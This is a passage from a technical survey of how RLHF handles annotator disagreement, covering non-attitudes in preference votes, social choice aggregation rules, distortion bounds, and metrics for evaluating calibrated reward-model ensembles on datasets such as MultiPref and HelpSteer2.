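They conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement and annotators' mistakes only a small part. Annotators disagree about responses that contain errors because some miss the errors or care less about them. Weighting annotators by reliability could help with some of those pairs, but it would do harm if it penalised everyone who likes short answers.

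But few of these causes are deep differences in values. For example, one prompt in the data told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server, and the other acted as one. Annotators who disagree about this pair may want the same thing from a chatbot but have read the request differently. The chatbot could ask users what they meant and let them choose the length of its answers.

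The percentages also depend on how researchers interpreted the examples. Three team members labelled 50 pairs from each dataset to check their agreement, which was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A researcher can see that one answer is longer, but not whether length decided an annotator's vote.

The same work tested whether reward models give smaller reward gaps to response pairs that annotators disagree on. It measured how often a sharply divided pair got a smaller gap than a pair on which people agreed, so guessing would score 50%. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model scored 46% when trained on majority labels and 44% when trained on every individual vote. A model that learned a mean and a variance for each response scored 62%. If disagreement reflects real preferences, training on every vote separately, as pooling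 allows, may not be enough to preserve it.

### Votes that express no stable preference

Both views so far assume that each vote reflects either a judgment about what is true or a personal preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some votes reflect neither. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers to the same question months apart can be almost unrelated.

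Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM chatbot conversations in which the same person rated an identical exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 32% as preferences formed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Carelessness or confusion explained 9%, and only one case looked like a real but unsettled view.

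These percentages come from 44 cases that the team selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all votes. The data are also ratings, which can change even if a person's ranking stays the same. Someone who gives a greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next may prefer it to a ruder greeting on both days.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

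Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators also flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed simulation, they drew panels of five from all annotators, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

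The flips show that the two halves judge differently, but not that the consistent half is right. The team measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as violence, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. People with settled views score well on this measure, but so do people who condemn everything on a topic, mild or severe. Filtering by it removed the more permissive voters, some of whom may have held their views sincerely. A filter meant to remove noise can therefore suppress a group's views, just as reliability weights can.

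Leaving random votes in is also a problem, because they can inflate support for the minority view. Suppose 70% of annotators have a preference and favour B over R by 80–20, while the other 30% have no preference and answer at random. The recorded split is 71–29, and more than half of R's votes are random. An ensemble of reward functions that reproduces this split would give too much weight to the preference for R, which only 14% of annotators hold.

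### What annotators are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether a dissenting vote is an error depends on why the developer consults annotators. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide because they represent the public, as legislators do. Coyne suggests which role suits which task, and the role affects how reliability weights should be used.

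| Task | Role of the annotators | A dissenting vote is | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a medication dose | Evidence about a fact | Probably an error | Suitable |
| Choosing an excited or neutral tone | Extension of the designers | A misjudgement of what the designers want | Suitable, if based on agreement with the designers |
| Judging whether song lyrics are offensive | Evidence about a community's views | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Suitable only for removing random votes |
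| Deciding whether to take a side in a political controversy | Authority | As legitimate as any other vote | Unsuitable |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their hiring criteria was whether applicants agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This is a sensible way to find people who can stand in for the designers, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public, because it would exclude people whose dissent the panel should record.

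Coyne thinks a company may decide the style of its own product. If so, the developer can settle many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, because length and format are largely matters of style. Users who want shorter answers might reply that the company should at least find out how many of them there are. The annotators' judgments would then be evidence of what users prefer.

A typical annotation task doesn't separate these roles. An annotator who picks the better of two answers about a drug judges accuracy, tone and length at once, and one reliability weight then applies to all three. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgement of each quality and treating each according to its role. Developers would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

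### Data that would separate the cases

A single vote from each person can't show which explanation is right. The table describes three populations that all split 60–40 in favour of B over R.

| Population | Votes for B | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries to find the better response and is right 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| 60% always prefer B and 40% always prefer R | 60% | 100% |
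| 20% always prefer B and the rest answer at random | 60% | 60% |

Repeating a question easily identifies the population with stable preferences. Distinguishing 52% from 60% takes a few hundred repeated questions. People may remember their first answer, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget, and that judging one annotator's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats.

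Having many people vote on each item helps distinguish dissent from carelessness. A careless annotator agrees with the majority about half the time, so someone who agrees much less often must be doing something systematic. On 20 items with a clear majority, a person clicking at random would agree with it four times or fewer only 0.6% of the time. An R supporter comparing similar responses could easily agree that rarely.

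Systematic dissent can still be a mistake, for instance when an annotator misreads the instructions and keeps choosing the worse answer. Developers can check for this by mixing in questions with known answers, such as arithmetic problems. If the R supporters do as well on these as the B supporters, carelessness or misread instructions are unlikely to explain their votes for R. The test is a weaker check on specialist knowledge, since a person can be good at arithmetic and wrong about drugs.

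Annotators can pass all of these checks and still interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently and get the arithmetic right, so a developer has to ask them how they understood the word to discover the difference.

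## What pairwise votes reveal and what they hide

Repeat and follow-up questions work only if a developer knows who gave each answer. Even an unlimited number of anonymous votes may not reveal which groups the annotators form or how strongly they feel.

### Different groups with the same vote shares

Suppose half of a population ranks response R over G over B, and the other half ranks B over G over R. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50. The vote shares are the same if half the people rank G over R over B and the other half rank B over R over G. But everyone's second choice is G in the first population and R in the second. A developer looking for a compromise that nobody ranks last would need to choose a different response for each population, but couldn't tell from the vote shares which population had voted.

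The problem gets worse with more responses. Three responses have six possible rankings, so it takes five numbers to describe how a population divides among them, but there are only three vote shares. Ten responses have 3.6 million rankings and 45 vote shares. The shares sometimes determine the mixture anyway. Because all five annotators in the example prefer R to G, only one mixture fits their vote shares.

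Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery use only vote shares, so they treat the two populations alike. Instant-runoff voting requires people's first choices, so it can't run on anonymous pairwise votes. A calibrated ensemble could fit the 50–50 splits with either pair of rankings. If the developer then shows the top response for each viewpoint, users might see R and B, or G and B.

Anonymous votes also hide which tastes go together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which people's rewards follow a joint normal distribution. If all responses have the same average reward, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Correlations matter when choosing several options to offer together. In survey data on sushi, a standard model without correlations selected two kinds of tuna as the best two-item menu. A model that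 learned correlations from choices among three items selected sea urchin and tuna, because people who dislike tuna tend to like sea urchin.

### Strength of preference

Suppose 60% of people prefer response B to response R by one point of reward, and 40% prefer R by five points. R's average reward is then 1.4 points higher. If the 60% instead prefer B by five points and the 40% prefer R by one, B's average is 2.6 points higher. If people always vote for the response they prefer, B gets 60% of the votes in both cases.

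Under the Bradley–Terry model, people vote more consistently when they feel strongly, so the votes carry some information about strength of preference. But the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a vote for the higher-reward response by 23 percentage points, while widening it from 7 to 8 raises it by less than a tenth of a point. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that vote shares identify the response with the highest average reward only if the chance of a vote rises linearly with the reward gap. That can't hold for large gaps, because the chance can't exceed 100%.

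The table shows three populations in which each person votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The last two columns give the share of people who would choose B every time if they answered the same question two or three times, with each answer independent of the others.

| Population | Average lead of B over R | Votes for B | B both times | B all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
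| 60% prefer B by 1.6, 40% prefer R by 8 | −2.2 | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| 60% prefer R by 1.6, 40% prefer B by 8 | +2.2 | 50% | 42% | 40% |

With one vote per person, the three populations look identical. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If there are at least two responses and two types of user, and the chance of a vote changes continuously with the reward gap, no method can learn how the responses rank by average reward without information about the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a narrower version, as had Procaccia and colleagues.

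Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But if votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%. Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery therefore all choose the medium summary, which has the lowest average reward.

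The team also measured how much the Borda order depends on which responses developers compare. They estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136, even though people's opinions stayed the same.

### A second vote from the same person

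Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the indifferent population in the table from the divided ones. If everyone were indifferent, we would expect 25% of people, the vote share squared, to choose B both times. Any excess over 25% means that people differ from one another.

Shirali and colleagues use this excess to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which in effect treats the vote share $p$ as if it came from one person with the average reward gap $\bar\Delta$. The correction adds the next term of a Taylor expansion:

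$$p\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the reward gap across people, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The developer needs a dataset with two votes from each person. The two votes can be on different questions, because a model trained on them can predict how often one person would choose the same response twice. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured the options in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward.

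The correction is only approximate. It can't distinguish the two divided populations in the table, which have the same vote share and the same share of double votes for B, but averages with opposite signs. A third vote would separate them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per person and task are needed to rank by average utility. Repeats help because they show how reliably a person chooses one option, and therefore how large that person's reward gap is. But no fixed number of repeats gives the exact average in every case, because people with gaps of 8 and 16 both choose their preferred response almost every time.

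An interface that forces a choice also records a preference for annotators who have none. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the average direction of preference but not the amount of lasting disagreement or the share of people who would rather not choose. Asking the same annotators repeatedly reveals the lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain reveals the share without a preference. The paper tests this only on synthetic data that matches the theory's assumptions.

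### The cost of an exact answer

An exact method exists if a developer can get a vote from every type of user on every pair. Shirali and colleagues train only on the pairs where all the types agree. This works because of a property of the logistic function, $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$. If type $u$ has reward gap $\Delta_u$ and the types vote independently, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all prefer } y)}{\Pr(\text{all prefer } y')}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}.$$

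The exponent is the average reward gap multiplied by the number of types, so the developer can recover the quantity they want, the average gap, from the unanimous votes.

But unanimity is rare when people disagree. Suppose the five annotators each represent a type, three prefer B to R by 1, and two prefer R to B by 1. All five vote for B 2.8% of the time and for R 1.0% of the time. The ratio is $e^1$, and dividing the exponent by five gives the correct average gap of 0.2. However, the method discards 96% of the pairs after the developer has paid for five votes on each.

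Choosing a better loss function can't put the discarded votes to use. The team proves that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer must ignore every pair on which annotators disagree. A developer can use all the votes by averaging separate reward models for each type, but this requires training and storing several models.

In a test with Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, the team simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous votes correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average reward, and one trained on unanimous votes correctly ordered 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. But the simulation redrew the votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the main drawback of requiring unanimous votes.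 The result for the ordinary reward model also shows that the impossibility theorem doesn't imply frequent mistakes.

### How much average reward a rule can lose

A developer who can't find the response with the highest average reward may still be able to limit the loss. Social choice theorists measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best possible average reward to the average reward of what a rule chooses. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

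Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for people whose rewards $r_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and who vote by the rule

$$\Pr(i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y')=\sigma\big(\eta\,[\,r_i(y)-r_i(y')\,]\big).$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how reliably people vote for the response they value more. At $\eta=0$ they vote at random, and at $\eta\approx4.6$ someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 votes for the wrong one 1% of the time. With one vote per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

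$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

An example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose $\eta\approx4.6$ and about 10% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 90% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.05. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so the votes on every pair split 50–50. The special response has an average reward of about 0.10, while the others have about 0.045. A rule that uses only these votes can do no better than pick at random, and if there are many responses it will almost certainly miss the special one.

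The maximal lottery's distortion is exactly $D(\eta)$, so no rule has a better guarantee. The Borda winner's distortion is higher than $D(\eta)$ but at most $D(\eta)^2$, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the lottery's distortion.

| $\eta$ | Chance of voting for a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lottery | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
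| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The difference comes from how many times each proof converts vote shares into average rewards. Each conversion introduces a factor of $D(\eta)$ because the logistic curve is not a straight line. The lottery at least ties with every response, including the one with the highest average reward, so its proof needs only one conversion. The Borda rule compares responses only through their results against random rivals, so its proof needs two.

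The gap can be far larger once developers penalise the language model for moving away from the base model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response that the base model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other responses in the wrong order. Because the penalty keeps the language model from producing this popular response, its output must come from the other two, and training favours the worse one. The distortion of standard RLHF then grows exponentially with $\eta$. Nash learning, which extends the lottery to whole language models, keeps its guarantee of $D(\eta)$ relative to the best model equally close to the base.

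This is a good argument for Nash learning if a developer fears the worst case. It is weak evidence about typical results, because a rule with a better guarantee can do worse on a particular population. In the earlier example for Maskin's defence of Borda, the five annotators value their first choice at 0.75, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0.25. R has an average reward of 0.60 and B has 0.55. At $\eta=10$, B beats R by about 56–44, so the lottery chooses B, while Borda chooses the better response, R. At $\eta=4.6$, both rules choose R, because R's supporters feel more strongly and so vote more reliably.

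The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard RLHF can do when the two match, as they roughly do if developers collect comparisons on the model's own outputs. They analyse one prompt at a time, so they leave out errors in generalising to new prompts.

### Asking for more than one vote

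Two votes from each person are enough to distinguish the two populations at the start of this section. Suppose the developer asks everyone to compare R with G and G with B. Half the people in the first population prefer both R to G and G to B, while nobody in the second does. With three responses, the developer can find the share of every ranking from two linked votes per person, because someone ranks R over G over B exactly when they prefer R to G and G to B.

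Longer lists need further assumptions. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, that everyone's weight vector has the same length, and that the developer can create comparisons in every direction of the feature space. They prove that two votes per person then identify the population's whole distribution of weights. The data needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of features.

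Under these assumptions, one vote per person is enough to identify the average reward, which seems to contradict the impossibility theorem. The method records the feature difference between the two responses when a person prefers the first one, and zero otherwise. Over random comparisons, the average record is proportional to the person's weights, with the same factor for everyone, so averaging over many people gives the population's average weights. This works because the equal-length assumption rules out populations in which some people care much more than others. If the assumption is false, the method gives people with weak preferences as much influence as people with strong ones.

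One ungraded vote per person can't show how people differ. If half the population has the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever the two groups disagree about. One graded vote per person, which also records whether the preference is stronger than some threshold, identifies the whole distribution of weights. The strength ratings that developers usually discard could provide this information. But the proof assumes that everyone uses the same threshold, and one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

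Asking people to pick the best of three responses also distinguishes the two populations, because it reveals their first choices. Combined with pairwise votes, it gives the share of every ranking of the three:

$$\Pr(\text{R over G over B})=\Pr(\text{G over B})-\Pr(\text{G is best of the three}).$$

Everyone who prefers G to B either ranks G first or ranks R above both. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend this to any number of responses by assuming normally distributed rewards, and prove that best-of-three choices then identify all the correlations. The data needed grows with the square of the number of responses, which is manageable for a sushi menu but not for a language model's unlimited outputs, unless responses share features. The gain on real data was small. When predicting a person's remaining choices, the model scored 68% on one sushi dataset, against 66% for a standard model without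 correlations, and the two were nearly equal on jokes and films.

Even a complete ranking from every person wouldn't reveal how strongly people feel without an assumption of this kind. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes to choose can carry information about strength of preference. Interfaces can easily record this time, and it would be useful if people decide faster when they feel strongly. But careless annotators are also fast, and longer responses take longer to read, so developers would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

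### What richer data can settle

Linked votes could settle several factual disputes between the approaches. They can show whether an even split comes from indifference or from two opposed groups, and whether the viewpoints in a calibrated ensemble match those of real people. Supporters of Borda and of majority rule also make different guesses about how strongly people hold their preferences. If repeated votes showed that minorities usually feel more strongly than majorities, the case for always following narrow majorities would be weaker.

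Other disputes would remain even if developers knew everyone's rewards. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who multiplies people's rewards, as the Nash welfare function does, prefers the first. Richer data can show how each response's rewards are distributed, but not how much inequality is acceptable.

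Shirali and colleagues favour averaging people's rewards, partly because comparisons don't reveal each person's zero point, which a rule such as maximising the lowest reward needs. But they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Averaging still requires a common scale for everyone's rewards. Gölz and colleagues put all rewards between 0 and 1, and Ge and colleagues give everyone weight vectors of the same length. Both choices limit how much any one person can count. Votes can't establish that such a limit is fair, however many are collected, so a developer has to defend it.

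## Measuring success against majorities and against vote shares

Developers usually check how a reward model handles disagreement by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it picks the answer that most annotators preferred. Accuracy suits a model that has to pick one answer for everyone, but it can't show whether the model has learned how annotators' votes are split. Comparing predictions with vote shares instead can reverse the ranking of methods.

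### Four measures for a pair of responses

Suppose a model predicts that a fraction $\hat p$ of annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the actual vote share is $p$. A developer can keep $\hat p$ itself (a soft prediction) or only the response it favours (a hard prediction, with $h=1$ if $\hat p>\tfrac12$ and $h=0$ otherwise). The developer can then compare either prediction with the vote share $p$ or with a majority label $m$, which is 1 if most annotators prefer $y$. Halpern and colleagues match each combination with a measure of success.

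| Measure | Prediction | Compared with | Formula for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hard | Majority label | $\mathbf 1[h=m]$ |
| Cross-entropy | Soft | Majority label | $-[\,m\ln\hat p+(1-m)\ln(1-\hat p)\,]$ |
| Regret | Hard | Vote share | $h(1-p)+(1-h)p-\min(p,1-p)$ |
| Brier score | Soft | Vote share | $(\hat p-p)^2$ |

Each measure is then averaged over all pairs. The average Brier score is the mean squared error in the definition of pairwise calibration.

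Regret is zero when the model ranks a pair the same way as the majority, and otherwise equals the majority's margin. Ranking a 51–49 pair wrongly gives a regret of 0.02 and ranking a unanimous pair wrongly gives a regret of 1, while accuracy counts each as one mistake. The rate of reversed majorities that *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports for the Habermas Machine data has the same weakness as accuracy, because it ignores the size of the margin.

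Papers define the Brier score in slightly different ways. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) adds up the squared errors for all labels, so when there are two responses, the score is twice the squared error for one label. It also reports the Manhattan distance, which uses absolute errors.

### Scores for the five annotators

In the running example, all five annotators prefer R to G, and three prefer B to both R and G. The table gives scores for five ways of representing these votes. The first two are orders treated as hard votes, so they predict 0% or 100% for every pair.

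| Method | Accuracy | Regret | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda order (R, B, G) as hard votes | 67% | 0.067 | infinite | 0.173 |
| Majority order (B, R, G) as hard votes | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels, as probabilities | 100% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.074 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to vote shares, as probabilities | 67% | 0.067 | 0.43 | 0.031 |
| Two-function calibrated ensemble | 100% | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |

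The Bradley–Terry fit to vote shares ties for last place on accuracy because it puts R above B. It comes second on squared error, well ahead of the majority order, because its predictions are never off by more than 18 percentage points. The majority order predicts every majority correctly, but its predictions are off by 40 points on two of the three pairs.

Cross-entropy against the majority label gives a third order. It ranks the perfectly calibrated ensemble behind the fit to majority labels, which exaggerates both 3–2 votes. This measure penalizes a prediction of 60% as too low even when exactly 60% of people agree. Comparing predictions with every individual vote, as the soft-label loss does, removes the problem.

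When each pair has only one vote, accuracy measures agreement with a randomly chosen annotator. Even the majority order scores only 73% in the example, so a model with 73% accuracy on such data may already predict which response most people prefer in every pair.

Halpern and colleagues call accuracy "ill-suited" to their ensembles, because the ensembles aren't meant to predict the majority's choice. This objection holds for a system that offers several viewpoints. A developer who must show everyone the same answer has more reason to care about regret, and a perfect ensemble and a plain majority order do equally well on that measure.

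### The same reversal in a trained model

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar reversal in trained models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 items. Kohli fine-tuned the same language model on majority labels and on the full distribution of votes.

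| Measure on held-out items | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Expected calibration error against the majority label (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Brier score against the vote distribution (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.079 |

The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. Majority labels do clearly better on expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it matches the majority. Vote distributions do better just as clearly on the Brier score, so reporting only one of these two measures could support either method, depending on which was chosen.

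Kohli also tried label smoothing, which mixes every majority label with the same small amount of uncertainty and needs no extra votes. The best setting lowered the Brier score to 0.095, more than half the way from 0.118 to 0.079. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model less confident on every item, and the rest from learning which items divide people. The same could be true of reward models, although they face a different task.

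### Comparing whole rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of $m$ responses by counting the pairs they order the same way, $C$, and the pairs they order differently, $D$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The Borda and majority orders in the example agree on two pairs out of three, so their tau is 0.33. The majority order has an average tau of 0.47 with the five annotators' rankings, and the Borda order has an average of 0.33. The Kemeny ranking always has the highest average, because it minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the annotators.

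A ranking can have a high tau with the group's ranking and still represent a minority poorly. The majority order's average tau of 0.47 comes from a perfect score with each of the three B supporters and −0.33 with each of the two R supporters.

How often individual annotators agree with the group helps to show what a good score is for a reward model. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had five experts compare paintings in each of three categories of Chinese art. On average, an expert's ranking ordered 79% of pairs the same way as the group's consensus, even though that expert had contributed to the consensus. A reward model that matched the consensus on 79% of pairs would therefore agree with it about as well as a typical expert does.

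### Noise from small panels

The vote share in a small panel often differs from the population's, so even a perfect prediction of the population share $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$ when scored against $n$ votes. With a population share of 60% and four votes, this error is 0.06. The table shows how other predictions for this pair would score.

| Prediction | Squared error against the true share | Expected squared error against four votes |
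|---|---|---|
| 60% for the preferred response | 0 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 100% for the preferred response | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The noise doesn't change the order of the predictions, but it makes ratios between recorded scores misleading. A score of 0.07 looks almost as good as 0.06, although the model that scored 0.07 has learned nothing about the pair. About a hundred such pairs are enough for the difference of 0.01 to reach two standard errors.

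Developers can estimate the noise and subtract it. If $\hat q$ is the recorded share on a pair with $n\ge2$ votes, then $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(n-1)$ equals the noise on average. With a single vote per pair, the formula is undefined, and a developer can compare models but can't tell how far the best one is from perfect.

Absolute error lacks this property. For the same pair, the prediction with the lowest expected absolute error against four votes is 50%, not 60%, because a 2–2 split is the median outcome. A test that uses the Manhattan distance on small panels can therefore favour a model that predicts the wrong vote share.

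### The test on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues tested their calibrated ensembles on four datasets in which at least two annotators judged every pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Training and test prompts | Annotators | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4,791 and 532 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 9,402 and 1,000 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
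| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 10,000 and 1,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 729 and 845 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

The last column is the average share of votes for the response that won the pair. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two subject experts judged each pair, and the team used their overall preferences. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response separately, so the team turned their helpfulness ratings into votes. The Reddit pairs are summaries of posts, and the team kept only the small part of the original dataset with more than one vote per pair.

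PersonalLLM's ten "annotators" are existing reward models, and a model's vote is whichever response in a pair it scores higher. Results on this dataset therefore show whether the method can reproduce disagreement among reward models, not people. PersonalLLM is also by far the largest dataset and has the most votes per pair. If those ten models are the whole population of interest, their recorded votes contain no sampling noise.

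For each dataset, the team trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, using the procedure that fits each new model to the errors of the earlier ones. They then measured the squared error on held-out prompts as the ensemble grew. Their benchmark was the lowest error that any single reward function could reach if it counted as a hard vote:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{p_i^2,\,(1-p_i)^2\},$$

where $p_i$ is the recorded vote share on pair $i$. Ensembles of two to four models beat this floor on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six.

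This benchmark is generous to a single reward function in one respect, because it assumes that the function picks the recorded winner of every test pair, including those that won by chance. No real model could reach the floor on pairs like the one with a true share of 60% and four votes. The expected floor for that pair is 0.118, while a function that always picks the truly preferred response has an expected error of 0.22.

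### What the floor leaves out

The benchmark is much less generous in another respect, because it ignores the gaps between rewards, which a Bradley–Terry model uses to predict vote shares. Halpern and colleagues report no comparison with a Bradley–Terry model that uses these predictions. The first member of their ensemble learns from vote shares, but the evaluation counts its output only as a hard vote.

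How much this matters can be worked out from the average majority shares. On a pair with majority share $p$, the floor is $(1-p)^2$. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The difference is

$$(1-p)^2-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2=\tfrac34-p.$$

So a constant prediction of 50% beats the floor whenever the average majority share is below 75%. It wins by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and loses by about 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit. (These averages describe the datasets as a whole, so the two close results could go the other way on the test prompts.)

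An ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions that rank responses in opposite orders also makes this constant prediction, 50% for every pair. On MultiPref, it would beat the floor by a clear margin without having learned anything about people's preferences.

A slightly better baseline keeps the single majority reward order and adds one number, the average majority share $\bar p$, which it predicts as the confidence for every pair. Its error is lower than the floor by exactly $(1-\bar p)^2$, which is 0.14 on MultiPref, 0.07 on HelpSteer2, 0.06 on PersonalLLM and 0.03 on Reddit. Like the floor, this baseline assumes that the order matches every recorded majority, so a trained model would do worse.

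The average majority share reported for MultiPref, 63%, is also lower than random clicking would produce. Four people clicking at random would average 69%, because some of their votes would split 3–1 or 4–0 by chance. Something in the processing, perhaps the treatment of ties, probably made the panels look more evenly split than they were. On HelpSteer2, random clicking would give about 72% or 73%, close to the reported 74%. When recorded votes look this random, a model that is unsure about everything will score well.

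The experiment therefore shows that several hard votes can reproduce a split better than one hard vote. It does not show whether several reward functions predict vote shares better than one reward function with sensible gaps between its scores.

Two of the datasets are poorly suited to answering that question. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so each pair stands alone, and a single Bradley–Terry model that is free to choose its rewards can match any vote share on such a pair. The model's error of 0.031 in the five-annotator example arises because three vote shares constrain the same three rewards. MultiPref has only about two pairs per prompt, so few such conflicts can arise. PersonalLLM is much better suited because it includes all 28 pairs among the eight responses to each training prompt.

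Judging a reward function by its order is still reasonable if the developer plans to optimise strongly against it. Strong optimisation turns even the standard fit's 58–42 prediction for R against B into a near-certain choice of R, so treating the reward model as a hard vote describes the product fairly well. But then the comparison should use answers from the fine-tuned language models, and Halpern and colleagues did not fine-tune any.

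### Whether the reward functions differ

An ensemble could also match the vote shares with functions that are nearly copies of one another. To rule this out, Halpern and colleagues took 50 prompts, generated 100 varied responses to each with the starting language model, and had every reward function rank them. For the first three datasets the prompts came from PRISM, which covers controversial and value-laden topics. The table summarises their Kendall's tau values for pairs of functions, averaged over prompts.

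| Dataset | Lowest tau | Highest tau | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | −0.33 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| PersonalLLM (seven functions) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The functions clearly differ, since an average tau of 0.15 means that two of them order about 58% of pairs the same way, when unrelated functions would agree on 50%. The averages rise in the same order as the majority shares, from MultiPref to Reddit, as they should if the functions reflect how much annotators disagree.

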